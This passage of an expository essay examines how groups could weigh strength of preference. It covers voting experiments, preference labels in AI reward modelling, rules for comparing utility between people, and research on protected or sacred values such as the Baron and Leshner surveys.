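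After exclusions, 306 people used storable votes, with one regular vote on each proposition and one bonus vote. The other 313 used a simplified form of quadratic voting. Each could cast four votes with a weight of 1, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5, or one with a weight of 2. Concentrating votes reduced a person's total weight from 4 to as little as 2.

In both groups, all four results were the same as under majority voting. The result on the immigration proposition came closest to changing. Among the people with storable votes, 129 opposed it and 125 supported it, although the supporters had given it more points in total. The bonus votes should have helped the supporters, but the proposition still failed, by 181 votes to 170.

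Four results in each group are not much evidence, so Casella and Sanchez simulated 10,000 electorates for each group by drawing its members at random, with repeats. They also tried four assumptions about how people use their votes. On average, a minority won at least one of the four propositions in 35% of the simulations with storable votes and 30% of those with quadratic voting.

The researchers scored these results on a scale where 0% is the result expected from tossing a coin for each proposition and 100% means that the side with more points always wins. In one set of simulations, storable votes scored 85% and majority voting 71%. In the other, quadratic voting scored 98% and majority voting 94%. None of these differences was statistically significant. A minority's victory could also make the result worse. In some simulations with at least one such victory, the winning sides had fewer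 points in total than under majority voting. This happened in 11% of those simulations for storable votes and 31% for quadratic voting.

The difference between the two methods partly reflects the samples. When Casella and Sanchez pooled the groups, minorities won at least once in 34% of simulations with quadratic voting and 18% with storable votes, and the two methods caused losses about equally often (13% and 14%). People also concentrated their votes more than they should have in theory. In the quadratic group, 40% cast a single heavy vote, although only 24% should have, based on their own points.

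The results are encouraging for a minority that is nearly as large as the majority, but they don't show that 10% of people could outweigh 60%. In this version of storable votes, each supporter can cast at most two votes on a proposition and each opponent casts at least one, so a minority needs more than a third of the voters to win. For ten people to outweigh sixty, each of the ten would need more than six votes.

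### Strength ratings in AI training

Developers of AI models also choose between collecting rankings and measuring strengths. They commonly train language models by showing people two answers and asking which is better, because people find this easier than giving a meaningful score, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. But a choice alone doesn't show whether the better answer corrects a dangerous medical error or just improves the spelling. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five people how much they would pay for the better answer in more than 25,000 pairs, which took about 6–10% longer than asking for a choice. They trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices alone. On new pairs, the two models favoured the better answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When the researchers weighted each pair by the stated payment, the model trained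 on amounts led by 56.7% to 52.8%. It did better on the important comparisons but worse on others, such as those about style. The payments were hypothetical, and the researchers were trying to serve a single developer's preferences, not to settle disagreements between people.

Other results are less favourable to stated strengths. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset in which 227 people compared answers and marked each preference as slight or clear. Training on these labels raised the score on a standard test by only 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Training on how much four people agreed about each pair raised it by 3 points. But agreement is closer to a headcount than to strength of preference, since four people can all slightly prefer the same answer. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticises most existing uses of graded preferences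 for having no model of how people assign the grades. *GOPO* (2026) avoids the problem by training on only the order of the scores a model gives to answers, not the size of the gaps between them.

### Inferring strength instead of asking

If an AI could infer strengths of preference from people's behaviour or brains, as Yudkowsky imagined, people could no longer gain by exaggerating their preferences on a form. The simplest evidence would be how consistently someone chooses one option over another. But Whitfill and Slocum point out that people almost always choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. The choices are equally consistent, although the medical advice matters far more.

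The time people take to choose may also indicate how strong their preference is. Someone who strongly prefers to skip a product tends to do so quickly, according to *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024). Response times also cost almost nothing to collect, according to *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025). Researchers often model a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence that ends when it reaches a threshold. The evidence builds up faster when there is a larger gap between how much the person values each option. Suppose the gap is large enough for someone to choose their favourite 98% of the time. In a simple version of this model, doubling the gap would raise that figure to almost 100%, which an observer would hardly notice, but would cut the average decision time nearly in half.

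*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that an AI can't always learn a new person's values from either-or choices alone, and uses this model of decisions to show how response times can supply the missing information. But real response times performed poorly when Kaufmann and colleagues used them as a sign of strength in the same dataset, perhaps because people had also spent time on other questions about each pair. People who learned that fast answers counted for more could also answer quickly on purpose, so inferring strength would not necessarily end exaggeration.

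Even perfect data would not settle what counts as strength of preference. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. An AI will conclude that she prefers speed if it observes her driving, but that she prefers to save energy if it asks how she thinks she should drive. Baum thinks either conclusion could be considered her true view. Since the two methods can give different answers about which option she prefers, they can also give different answers about how strongly she prefers it.

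Even if an AI could scan a person's brain with great accuracy, its designers would still have to choose what to measure. They could choose how strongly she feels at the moment, what she would give up to get her way, or how well her view survives reflection. The father who panics about the new road might have the strongest preference by the first standard, and the judge who calmly opposes the death penalty might have it by the last.

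## Comparing strength between people

Even if the ratings X, Y and Z gave in the earlier example were perfectly accurate, the group couldn't add them up until it decided how much one person's point is worth in terms of another's. When all points counted equally, A won with 195 points to C's 190 and B's 105.

If each of Z's points is worth k of anyone else's, A's total becomes 100 + 95k and C's becomes 90 + 100k, so C overtakes A once k is more than 2. If instead each of Y's points is worth m of anyone else's, A stays at 195, B gets 5 + 100m and C gets 100 + 90m. C overtakes A once m is more than about 1.06, and B overtakes C once m is more than 9.5.

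| Value of a point | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for everyone | 195 | 105 | 190 | A |
| Z's points worth 3 of the others' | 385 | 105 | 390 | C |
| Y's points worth 10 of the others' | 195 | 1,005 | 1,000 | B |

X, Y and Z give the same ratings in every row, so only the comparison between people changes the winner.

### The sceptical case

Long before Arrow, economists doubted that strength of preference could be compared between people. Narens and Luce (1983) trace the usual argument to William Stanley Jevons, who saw no way to compare the amount of feeling in one mind with that in another. Lionel Robbins repeated the argument in 1932, writing that introspection tells each of us only about our own mind. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, quotes his conclusion: "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people."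 Arrow built his theorem on the same view.

Watching how people behave doesn't help either, because doubling all of Z's numbers gives a scale that predicts the same choices, including choices between lotteries. Two thermometers with unmarked scales pose a similar problem, but we can solve it by dipping both in the same water. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa complained in 1957 that utility seems to lack any such "outside thing" for two people to measure.

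Yet people compare strengths of preference all the time. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. He accepts that we often get such judgments wrong, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but denies that this makes them meaningless. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, give the example of Donald, who donates $5 so that a child can sleep under a mosquito net. They find a theory implausible if it denies that Donald loses far less than the child can expect to gain. They add that economists who try to judge policies without comparing people usually end up making a bad comparison anyway, by assuming that an extra dollar benefits everyone equally.

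These examples involve large differences, however. Someone who knew X, Y and Z well might be confident that Y doesn't care 9.5 times as much as the others, and so rule out B. To choose between A and C, they would have to know whether Y's points are worth 1.05 or 1.07 times as much as the others', and everyday judgment is far less precise than that.

List takes a position between Robbins and Harsanyi. He grants that the evidence may never settle how two people's utilities compare, but he points out that translation faces a similar problem. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that two incompatible translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers of a language say and do. People translate anyway, because long-standing conventions favour one manual. List thinks people could settle comparisons of utility similarly, by giving moral significance to certain states of affairs or by assuming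 a fixed link between utility and something observable. They would have reasons for their choice, even though the evidence alone didn't determine it.

### Sen's theorem

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that a group still can't meet Arrow's requirements if it uses each person's strength scale but doesn't compare strengths between people. In his version, everyone submits a full strength scale instead of a ranking. The independence condition is looser than Arrow's, because the group's ranking of two options may depend on the numbers people give to those two, but it still may not depend on any other option.

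If nothing fixes the units or the zero points, the group must reach the same result when any one person's numbers are multiplied by a positive factor or shifted by a constant. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Take any two options, such as A and C. X rates them 100 and 0, Y rates them 0 and 90, and Z rates them 95 and 100. The group may look at no other numbers.
2. Divide X's numbers by 100 and Y's by 90. Subtract 95 from both of Z's and divide the results by 5. X now rates the options 1 and 0, while Y and Z both rate them 0 and 1.
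3. All these changes are permitted, so the group must rank A and C exactly as it did before.
4. The same method can turn any gap into a gap of 1, or of any other size, but it can never reverse one. So the group's ranking of A and C can depend only on who prefers which.
5. This is true of every pair, so the group is back to using rankings alone, and Arrow's theorem applies.

Multiplying all of X's numbers by the same positive number leaves X's preference for A over B 19 times as strong as X's preference for B over C. But the group can't use this ratio if it looks at only two options at a time. It can avoid the theorem's conclusion either by comparing strength between people or by letting a third option affect how it ranks the other two, as the Borda count does. This may be why *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) rejects a narrow reading of the old claim that social choice requires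 comparisons of welfare but defends a broader one.

### Comparable units are enough

To add up strengths, a group has to compare only the units of people's scales, meaning how much a one-point gain or loss matters to each person. It doesn't have to compare levels, meaning how well off each person is overall. If we add 500 to all of Y's ratings, as if Y were better off under every option, each option's total rises by 500 and A still wins. But if we multiply Y's ratings by 10, which changes the unit, B wins.

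Each person's utility scale may shift by its own amount, but all the scales must stretch by the same factor. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers studied this assumption in 1977. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) shows that a planner who measures everyone's utility in a common unit, and otherwise meets Arrow's requirements, must add the utilities.

Deciding who should get Harsanyi's concert ticket requires only comparable units, because the question is who would gain the most. A rule that puts the worst-off person first, like the one associated with the philosopher John Rawls, requires comparable levels instead. A group that can compare only units therefore can't give people extra weight for being badly off.

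Harsanyi also points out that if people have strength scales and we can compare their levels, we can compare their units too. Two matching points are enough to convert one scale to another, as the freezing and boiling points of water are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. The most popular rule for comparing people gets two such points by treating everyone's best option as equally good and everyone's worst as equally bad.

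### Running every scale from 0 to 100

This rule extends Green-Armytage's optional rescaling to every option, so that each person's favourite gets 100 and their least favourite gets 0. The numbers for X, Y and Z already have this form. Philosophers call this rescaling the zero-one rule, and economists call adding up the rescaled numbers "relative utilitarianism".

*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes that the rule stops people from gaining influence by reporting huge numbers. Anyone who multiplies all their ratings by a million ends up with the same scale as before. The rule also seems fair, because nobody can swing a result by more than 100 points. The group needs only the ratings to apply it.

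The drawback appears when somebody adds an option. Suppose the group considers a fourth option, D, which X rates 100 points below C and which Y and Z rate 0. X's ratings now run from 100 to −100, so the group has to halve the gaps between them to fit the same scale.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 52.5 | 50 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Z | 95 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 195 | 152.5 | 240 | 0 |

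C now wins by 240 points to 195. Nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C, and everyone prefers C to D, so D had no chance of winning. D still changed the result by cutting X's preference for A over C from 100 points to 50. This breaks the independence condition, including Sen's looser version. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that Arrow saw in 1951 that adding or removing a hopeless option could affect the rule's result.

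D could be less bad and still make C win, if X rated it more than about 5.3 points below C. Z therefore has a reason to nominate something that X would hate, as long as Y and Z don't find it worse than their own last choices.

Another problem is that the cycle returns if the group votes on two options at a time and rescales everyone's ratings for each vote. X's 5-point preference for B over C then becomes a 100-point preference, as does every other preference, however slight, so the group is back to majority voting. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prove in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that the same kind of problem affects every rule that adjusts people's scales separately for each decision according to a statistical property such as the range.

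They would instead set each person's scale once, by considering all the decisions that person might face. Adding D to the ballot doesn't change X's scale if the scale already takes account of D. A wider scale also gives people more weight on the questions they care about most. On a single yes-or-no question, the 0 to 100 rule turns everyone's preference into 100 points, so Yudkowsky's 60% would always beat the 10%. On a scale that covers many questions, the 10% could win if this question took up a much larger part of their scales than of the majority's.

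The wider scale is much harder to measure, though. Someone has to decide which possible decisions to include and how likely each one is. For a person who has imagined being tortured for a century, every ordinary political question may occupy a tiny part of the scale.

### Hausman's argument for the rule

Supporters usually defend the 0 to 100 rule as fair, but the philosopher Daniel Hausman defends it without appealing to fairness. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), he considers the theory that people are well off to the extent that their preferences are satisfied. If two people are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any satisfied preferences, so on this theory neither can be worse off than the other. Similarly, two people at the top must be equally well off. Hausman concludes that the rule is the only correct way to compare people whose scales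 have a top and a bottom.

Hausman's scale covers everything a person has thought of, not only the options on a ballot, so adding D would affect it only if D was new to that person. But he finds the results unacceptable, because people who are good at imagining bliss count as worse off than people with duller imaginations in the same circumstances. He blames the theory of welfare rather than the rule, and recommends giving up the theory.

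In a critical note with the same title, Weintraub replies that Hausman hasn't shown that the rule is the only possible one. She adds that if unfair comparisons are enough to refute a theory of welfare, they could undermine other plausible theories. MacAskill and colleagues also reject Hausman's claim, because other rules can put preferences on a common scale.

Even if Hausman is right about satisfaction, his argument doesn't show that everyone's preferences are equally strong. Ann and Ben may both get exactly the lunch they want, although Ann cares much more.

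### Equal variance and other statistical rules

A group could equalise something other than the range of each person's ratings. Sen objected in 1970 that a scale on which everyone's ratings start at 0 and add up to 1 seems just as fair. If everyone rates the same number of options, this equalises the gap between each person's average and worst ratings. In a discussion of moral theories, the philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why one shouldn't equalise the gap between the average and the best instead.

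MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, which is the average squared distance of a person's ratings from their mean. X's ratings of 100, 5 and 0 have a mean of 35 and lie 65, 30 and 35 points from it, so their variance is about 2,117. Z's variance is the same, but Y's is about 2,022, so the group stretches Y's scale by 2.3% to match. The table shows the effect of each rule on the original three options, with totals in X's points.

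| What the rule makes equal for everyone | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (0 to 100) | 195 | 105 | 190 | A |
| Variance | 195 | 107 | 192 | A |
| Average minus worst | 151 | 60 | 104 | A |
| Best minus average | 276 | 182 | 345 | C |

All four rules treat X, Y and Z alike, but they don't all produce the same winner. The last rule favours Y and Z because each likes two options nearly equally. This puts their averages close to their best ratings, so the rule has to stretch their scales a long way to match X's.

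The argument for equalising the variance of each voter's ratings is that it gives everyone an "equal say". Suppose one voter gives 100 to one of ten options and 0 to the other nine, while another gives 100 to five and 0 to five. Both use the full range, but the second voter's ratings separate many more pairs of options and have a variance of 2,500, compared with 900 for the first. Equalising the variance corrects for the second voter's extra influence. MacAskill and colleagues tried two ways of making "equal say" precise, and variance was the only measure that followed from reasonable assumptions in both. They describe their conclusion as tentative.

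The result still depends on which options are on the ballot. If the group calculates the variance from those options alone, adding D makes C the winner here too. The rule also gives everyone an equal say even when some people care more. If Z cares three times as much as the others about everything, the rule removes that difference, as the 0 to 100 rule does.

### Counting just-noticeable differences

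Another approach, proposed by the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1881, is to treat the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice as equal for everyone. Yew-Kwang Ng later revived the idea, and Ng (1997) argues more generally that economists should be willing to compare subjective feelings between people when a problem requires it.

To apply the idea to preferences, an observer could improve an option little by little until a person reliably prefers the improved version. Treating each such improvement as one step, the observer would then count how many steps separate A from C for each person. This is one of List's fixed links between utility and something observable. Adding D to the ballot would not change the number of steps between A and C, so this method, unlike the statistical rules, respects the independence condition.

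Its main weakness is that people who notice finer differences don't necessarily care more. A professional wine taster may distinguish forty grades of quality where a thirsty guest notices four, but the guest may want the wine just as badly. Suppose X and Y notice differences of 5 points on their scales and Z notices differences of 1. X's and Y's scales each contain 20 steps, and Z's contains 100. C wins with 118 steps to A's 115, although we have learned only that Z is more discerning.

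Counting more carefully can't test Edgeworth's assumption, because the count measures how many steps each person notices, not how much a step matters to them. If each of Z's steps matters a fifth as much as anyone else's, A wins again.

### Harsanyi's imagined exchange of places

Harsanyi's method relies on sympathy instead of statistics. An observer imagines being in each person's position with that person's tastes, not the observer's own. Philosophers call the resulting preferences "extended preferences". For example, an observer might prefer being Ann at the café, with Ann's tastes, to being Ben at the canteen, with Ben's.

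Comparing units requires lotteries as well. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the observer becomes X or Z, and the observer must first choose between A and C. Choosing A gives the observer X's first choice or Z's second, and choosing C gives X's last choice or Z's first. An observer who chooses A must think that X's preference between the two options is stronger than Z's.

By changing the odds, the observer can also estimate how much stronger one person's preference is than another's. X sees a gap of 100 points between A and C, and Z sees a gap of 5. If the observer doesn't mind which option wins when they have a 1 in 21 chance of becoming X and a 20 in 21 chance of becoming Z, X's and Z's points are worth the same, because 1 × 100 equals 20 × 5. If the observer doesn't mind at a 1 in 11 chance of becoming X, each of Z's points is worth two of X's, which is the ratio at which A and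 C tie.

This is close to what people do when they decide who should have a concert ticket. Harsanyi also had a reason to expect different observers to agree. He thought that differences in taste come from people's genes, upbringing and experience, and that the psychological laws behind them are the same for everyone. An observer who knew those laws could work out how much anyone would enjoy any position. In practice, observers know little about these laws and have to rely on rough estimates.

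The philosopher John Broome thinks the argument confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. In an example that Greaves and Lederman borrow from him, Olga values understanding more than money and wants to be an academic, while Neil prefers money and wants to be a banker. Even if Olga imagines having Neil's job, his love of money and the upbringing that produced it, she may still prefer the academic's life, because her own upbringing has shaped her view of his life. Neil may disagree for the same reason. Broome sees no reason why different people should have the same extended preferences.

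If Olga and Neil make different comparisons, the group has to combine them, which is another problem of social choice. *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) shows that a version of Arrow's theorem applies to this problem. Accepting only comparisons that everyone agrees on would leave most lives incomparable, since one dissenter can block a comparison. Greaves and Lederman advise supporters of the method to give up the independence condition at this stage.

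Greaves and Lederman don't think this would save the method as an account of what makes one person better off than another. It might contradict people's preferences about their own lives or produce very few comparisons. Its supporters could avoid both results by insisting that fully rational people always prefer the better life, so that all rational observers agree. But the account would then be circular, because it would use rational people's preferences to explain which life is better, and use the fact that a life is better to explain why rational people prefer it. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and that people are rational only if they believe the truths of mathematics.

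Hausman makes a related objection. If I would rather be Ann than Ben because I think Ann is better off, my preference can't be what makes her better off.

These objections are less damaging if the group only wants an estimate. An observer could try to discover a fact about X and Z that doesn't depend on the observer's preferences, as Harsanyi does when he tries to guess which friend would enjoy Mozart more. But the group would then need some other account of what that fact is.

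### Newer proposals

Greaves and Lederman suggest two alternatives to the exchange of places. One is to count positions in each person's ranking, which for a fixed list of options is the Borda count again. The other is to accept, as a basic fact that nothing else explains, that some people want things more than others do. We already say, for example, that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. They consider this idea promising but hardly explored, and there is not yet a way to measure strength with it.

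Barrett (2019), in *Interpersonal comparisons with preferences and desires*, argues that much of the difficulty comes from treating preferences and desires as the same thing. A preference ranks one thing above another, whereas a person can desire a single thing, and desire it strongly. Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, tries to explain how two people's desires could be comparable. On this account, the facts that determine what people want include how pleasant or unpleasant their experiences feel. This might work well for the father who panics about the road outside his daughter's school, but it seems less likely to work for the judge who calmly opposes the death penalty.

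Caradonna and Raines look for the missing "outside thing" in the options themselves. Suppose that, for each person, an extra day's holiday always adds the same amount of utility whatever else they have, so a second day adds as much as the first. We can then express each person's utility in days of holiday, and a difference of three units means the value of three days' holiday for everyone. Caradonna and Raines extend this idea from ordinary goods to any suitable family of changes in the world, and call people's utilities comparable if the same family can serve as a unit for all of them.

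Their definition rules out some sets of scales. In one of their examples, adding up people's gains in money ranks two tax reforms the opposite way from adding up comparable utilities. But several units can pass the test. For people who judge lotteries in von Neumann and Morgenstern's way, the permitted methods include adding their utilities as Harsanyi did, adding them after rescaling each person's to run from 0 to 1, and adding their logarithms. These methods can favour different options, so someone still has to choose a unit on economic or ethical grounds. Caradonna and Raines also don't claim that their units measure what people feel. A day's holiday may matter far more to an exhausted nurse than to a student, even though each of them values every extra day as much as the one before.

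### Whether ethical views are harder to compare

Most of these methods compare how much people gain or lose, but Baum needs to compare the strength of their ethical views. Someone can strongly want to ban factory farming for the animals' sake, yet gain nothing from a ban, and may even lose foods they enjoy. Theories that base welfare on preferences usually leave out this kind of preference. Greaves and Lederman, for instance, exclude the preferences that lead someone to donate to charity, because satisfying them doesn't obviously make the donor's own life better.

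Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, doubts that moral preferences have strengths that can be compared between people. He asks what would be morally better if the answer depended on the preferences of a group of well-informed, impartial advisers who disagreed. In ordinary speech, we can say that curing Ron's chronic headaches would improve his life more than a bigger television would. But it would be odd to tell Ron to give to Oxfam instead of Greenpeace because preventing hunger would make a bigger difference to his "moral satisfaction", and just as odd to say that a ban on factory farming would leave a believer in animal rights morally better off than a sceptic.

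Adler also thinks that people ordinarily call one thing morally better than another without saying by how much. That seems too strong, because, as MacAskill and colleagues point out, we can say that we have reason not to lie and a much stronger reason not to murder. One person's ethical view can therefore contain larger and smaller gaps, and the group could put them on a strength scale.

Comparing those gaps between two people's views is harder. Average utilitarians want the highest average well-being, while total utilitarians want the largest total. A policy that halves average well-being and quadruples the population would double the total, so average utilitarians must oppose it and total utilitarians must support it. MacAskill and colleagues ask whether the policy is more wrong on the average view than rejecting it is on the total view, and they see no obvious answer. We can't ask who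 would suffer more, as we could with Ann and Ben, because neither view is about what happens to the person who holds it.

Harsanyi's exchange of places is therefore a poor guide. If we imagine being the calm judge on the day of an execution, we might feel only mild distress and learn little about how firmly the judge opposes it. Harsanyi thought comparisons might be impossible when an observer can't understand why another person enjoys something, such as a very obscure form of abstract art. An observer baffled by someone's ethical view could face the same obstacle. Counting noticeable differences would be no better, since it would give extra weight to anyone trained to draw fine moral distinctions.

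The statistical rules apply more easily to ethical views. MacAskill and colleagues developed theirs mainly to compare moral theories, for people who are unsure which theory is right. The 0 to 100 rule and the equal-variance rule divide influence without measuring anyone's gain, so it doesn't matter that a conviction may bring its holder none. They do require scales with finite gaps, which people who refuse all trade-offs may not have. Under these rules, nobody can have stronger ethical views overall than anyone else, because a person's view can count for more on one question only if it counts for less on others. Ethical views are therefore no harder to compare than welfare when the aim is to divide influence fairly, but they are harder to compare when the aim is to discover whose conviction is really stronger, because there may be no gain or loss to look for.

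If Adler is right that moral preferences are only rankings, a group can't use strength. Unlike Arrow, he allows the group to leave some options unranked. He proves that only one rule then meets a set of conditions much like Arrow's, including independence and equal treatment of the advisers. That rule ranks one option at least as high as another only if every adviser does. X, Y and Z disagree about every pair in Baum's table, so the rule leaves all three options unranked, which avoids the cycle. Adler concedes that the rule may leave too much unranked, which would be a reason to drop the independence condition. The group could then use the Borda count, but it produces a three-way tie in Baum's table.

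## Views held as absolute

Even the statistical rules need the gaps between a person's ratings to be finite, and some people would deny that theirs are. Baum points out that people often hold protected values, also called sacred values, which they refuse to trade off against any other value. In Baum's example, one person believes that nobody may ever pollute the environment heavily, and another believes that nobody may ever stop people from driving as they like. An AI that measured these views might find that both are infinitely strong and directly opposed.

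Suppose X, Y and Z must choose a traffic rule for their town. Option A is a low speed limit, B is no limit, and C is a charge for driving fast. Y, a driver, likes B best, accepts C because anyone who pays may still drive fast, and finds A unacceptable whatever its benefits. Z, who opposes pollution, thinks C would reduce it most and A slightly less, and finds B unacceptable. X has no absolute views but likes A best and C least, because the rich would pay the charge and keep speeding. These are the rankings that produced the cycle.

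| | A (speed limit) | B (no limit) | C (charge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Y | −∞ | 100 | 90 |
| Z | 95 | −∞ | 100 |
| Total | −∞ | −∞ | 190 |

C wins because nobody rules it out. X's 100-point preference for A over C doesn't change the result, and wouldn't even if a million other people shared it.

If the charge turns out to be impractical, the group has to compare A with B, and infinity minus infinity has no definite value. The proof that totals can't form a cycle no longer applies, because it relied on subtracting one rating from another. Using very large numbers instead of infinity doesn't help. If Y rates A at minus one billion and Z rates B at minus two billion, A wins, but if we swap the two numbers, B wins.

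A single infinite strength can also override everyone else's preferences. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, imagine a survey that asks how much extra tax people would pay to save a forest. If one person says the forest has infinite value, the average is infinite, whatever everyone else says. The same person could decide questions that barely concern the forest, since a one-in-ten-million chance of an infinite loss is still an infinite loss on average. Almost any new road or power station carries some small risk of violating somebody's protected value.

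### Whether the strengths are really infinite

One reply to Baum is that people don't act as if any of their preferences were infinitely strong. Someone who says no amount of money is worth a life will still cross a busy street to collect $1,000, at a small risk of being killed.

Baron and Leshner agree that people break their protected values, but deny that this makes the values irrelevant to public policy. People who discover they have broken a protected value may regret doing so and keep the value. They may also want public decisions to follow the values they hold on reflection, as Baum's fast-driving environmentalist might. Baron and Leshner therefore tested whether people would still call a value absolute after thinking about it.

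In their first experiment, an interviewer read 50 students a list of 13 actions, such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest. On average, the students called 57% of the actions unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. When the interviewer asked them to imagine benefits that would justify these actions, they thought of some in about half the cases, but they changed their answers in only about 10%. In a second experiment, another 50 people could choose from a list of possible justifications, such as saving a life. In 34% of cases they accepted none of them and couldn't imagine any situation in which the action would be acceptable. (The list included some extreme actions, such as dropping an atom bomb.)

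Small risks had more effect. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine that they were regulators deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The wheat might, for example, halve child malnutrition in the poorest countries but drive a wild plant to extinction. In some cases people said they would accept the wheat only if it did no harm, or would not accept it even then. The table shows how often they still approved it in those cases when the benefit was certain.

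| Chance of harm | Approval where the value was protected | Approval in other cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

If the harm were infinitely bad, no benefit of finite value could justify even the smallest of these risks. People might treat a one-in-ten-million risk as zero, so Baron and Leshner also varied the amount of harm in another experiment, from one occurrence to 125. People with protected values accepted fewer actions as the amount rose, just as they did for their other values. This is hard to explain if a single occurrence is already infinitely bad.

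Baron and Leshner also asked people to imagine being president of the United States and having to cut one of two government programmes. When both programmes served protected values, people called neither cut morally wrong in 66% of cases and both wrong in 7%. But these people held both of the conflicting values themselves, whereas Y and Z each hold only one, so neither has a reason of their own to compromise.

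Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". The results on risk support this better than the interviews, in which most people who thought of a counterexample kept their original answer. Even at the smallest risk, people did not approve the wheat in more than half of the cases where they had a protected value. Some of these refusals may have been because the benefit was modest, since one version of the wheat only made farming cheaper. The experiments show that many people who call a value absolute, though not necessarily all, will accept some trade-offs.

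### Rules about actions

Protected values might instead be absolute rules about what people may do, whatever the results, rather than strengths of preference. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca proposed this in *Protected Values* (1997). Ritov and Baron tested the idea in *Protected values and omission bias* (1999) with questions like the following. A dam threatens 20 species of fish with extinction. Opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out 2 species downstream. What is the largest number of downstream extinctions at which you would still open the dam?

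In three experiments, people with protected values were more reluctant than others to cause harm in order to prevent greater harm. In one scenario, opening a dam would save 20 species but cause other extinctions. Someone who cared only about the number of species should accept up to 19 extinctions, but some people wouldn't cause even one. A rule against causing extinctions can explain this, but an infinite dislike of extinctions can't, because refusing to open the dam leads to more of them. In one experiment, however, some people were more willing to sacrifice a value to prevent a loss than to achieve a gain, so even these rules may have exceptions.

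Later experiments make the pattern less certain. In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin gave half of their 74 students questions in Ritov and Baron's form. The other half had to say yes or no to each number in a series, such as 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 extinctions. Students with protected values accepted less harm than students without them when given the original form, but more when given the series. Bartels and Medin suggest that the original question draws attention to whether to act at all, and the series to the overall benefit.

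In another paper, *Protected Values*, Tanner and Medin found that people with protected values were, if anything, keener to act. They asked 78 students to choose between acting and doing nothing in four environmental scenarios. Those with many protected values chose to act 66% of the time, compared with 45% for those with few. But they counted a value as protected if a student said that people should act "no matter how small the benefits". Such students already accepted a duty to act, so the result is less surprising than it looks. *Chapter 4 Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments* argues that absolute duties of this kind are relatively rare because they could create infinite obligations, such as having to keep saving species without ever stopping.

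Students with many protected values also gave steadier answers in Tanner and Medin's study. Describing the same outcomes as losses instead of gains didn't change their choices, but it did change those of students with few protected values. A group that wants to know what people think might therefore have good reason to take absolute views seriously, even if those views aren't infinitely strong.

### Offers of money

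Most of these participants were students considering imaginary decisions. *Reframing Sacred Values*, by Atran and Axelrod, contrasts experiments that rely, as is usual, on American college student volunteers with random surveys of people involved in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, by Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), reports surveys of 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All of them opposed the concessions in the study, and 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees regarded the main issues as sacred, meaning they believed no benefit to their people could justify a compromise.

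The researchers randomly gave each person one of three kinds of hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment with the Palestinian students, the deals were:

- The Palestinians would have their own state but give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem.
- They would do the same, and Israel would pay each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years.
- They would do the same without payment, and Israel would formally give up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank.

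An added benefit such as money reduced anger and support for violent opposition among students and settlers who did not regard the issue as sacred, but increased both among those who did. Symbolic concessions by the other side roughly halved the odds that Palestinian students with sacred values would express intense anger and disgust, and cut the odds of intense support for violence among settlers with sacred values to a quarter.

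Adding $1,000 a year should make a finite loss less bad and leave an infinite loss equally bad, so neither explains why the money made people angrier. It seems more likely that people took the payment as an insult, which made the deal worse. A group could allow for this by treating a speed limit with compensation for drivers as a separate option and asking Y to rate it. But it shouldn't measure Y's strength of preference by asking how much money Y would accept, because Y may reject every sum and still be open to other compromises. Ginges and colleagues point out that refusing money for a value doesn't make its worth infinite. But they measured anger and support for violence, not whether people would accept the deals, so people who reacted less strongly to a symbolic concession may still have rejected the deal.

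### Four ways to count an absolute view

A group could cap the strength of absolute views, rank them above all others, treat them as vetoes, or treat them as very strong but finite. The table shows how each approach would settle the town's traffic rule.

| Treatment | Winner among A, B and C | Winner if C is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Cap, with no rating below 0 | A | A |
| Cap, with no rating below −1,000 | C | A |
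| Absolute views rank above all others | C | A |
| Absolute views are vetoes | C | None |
| Absolute views are very strong but finite | Depends on the estimates | Depends on the estimates |

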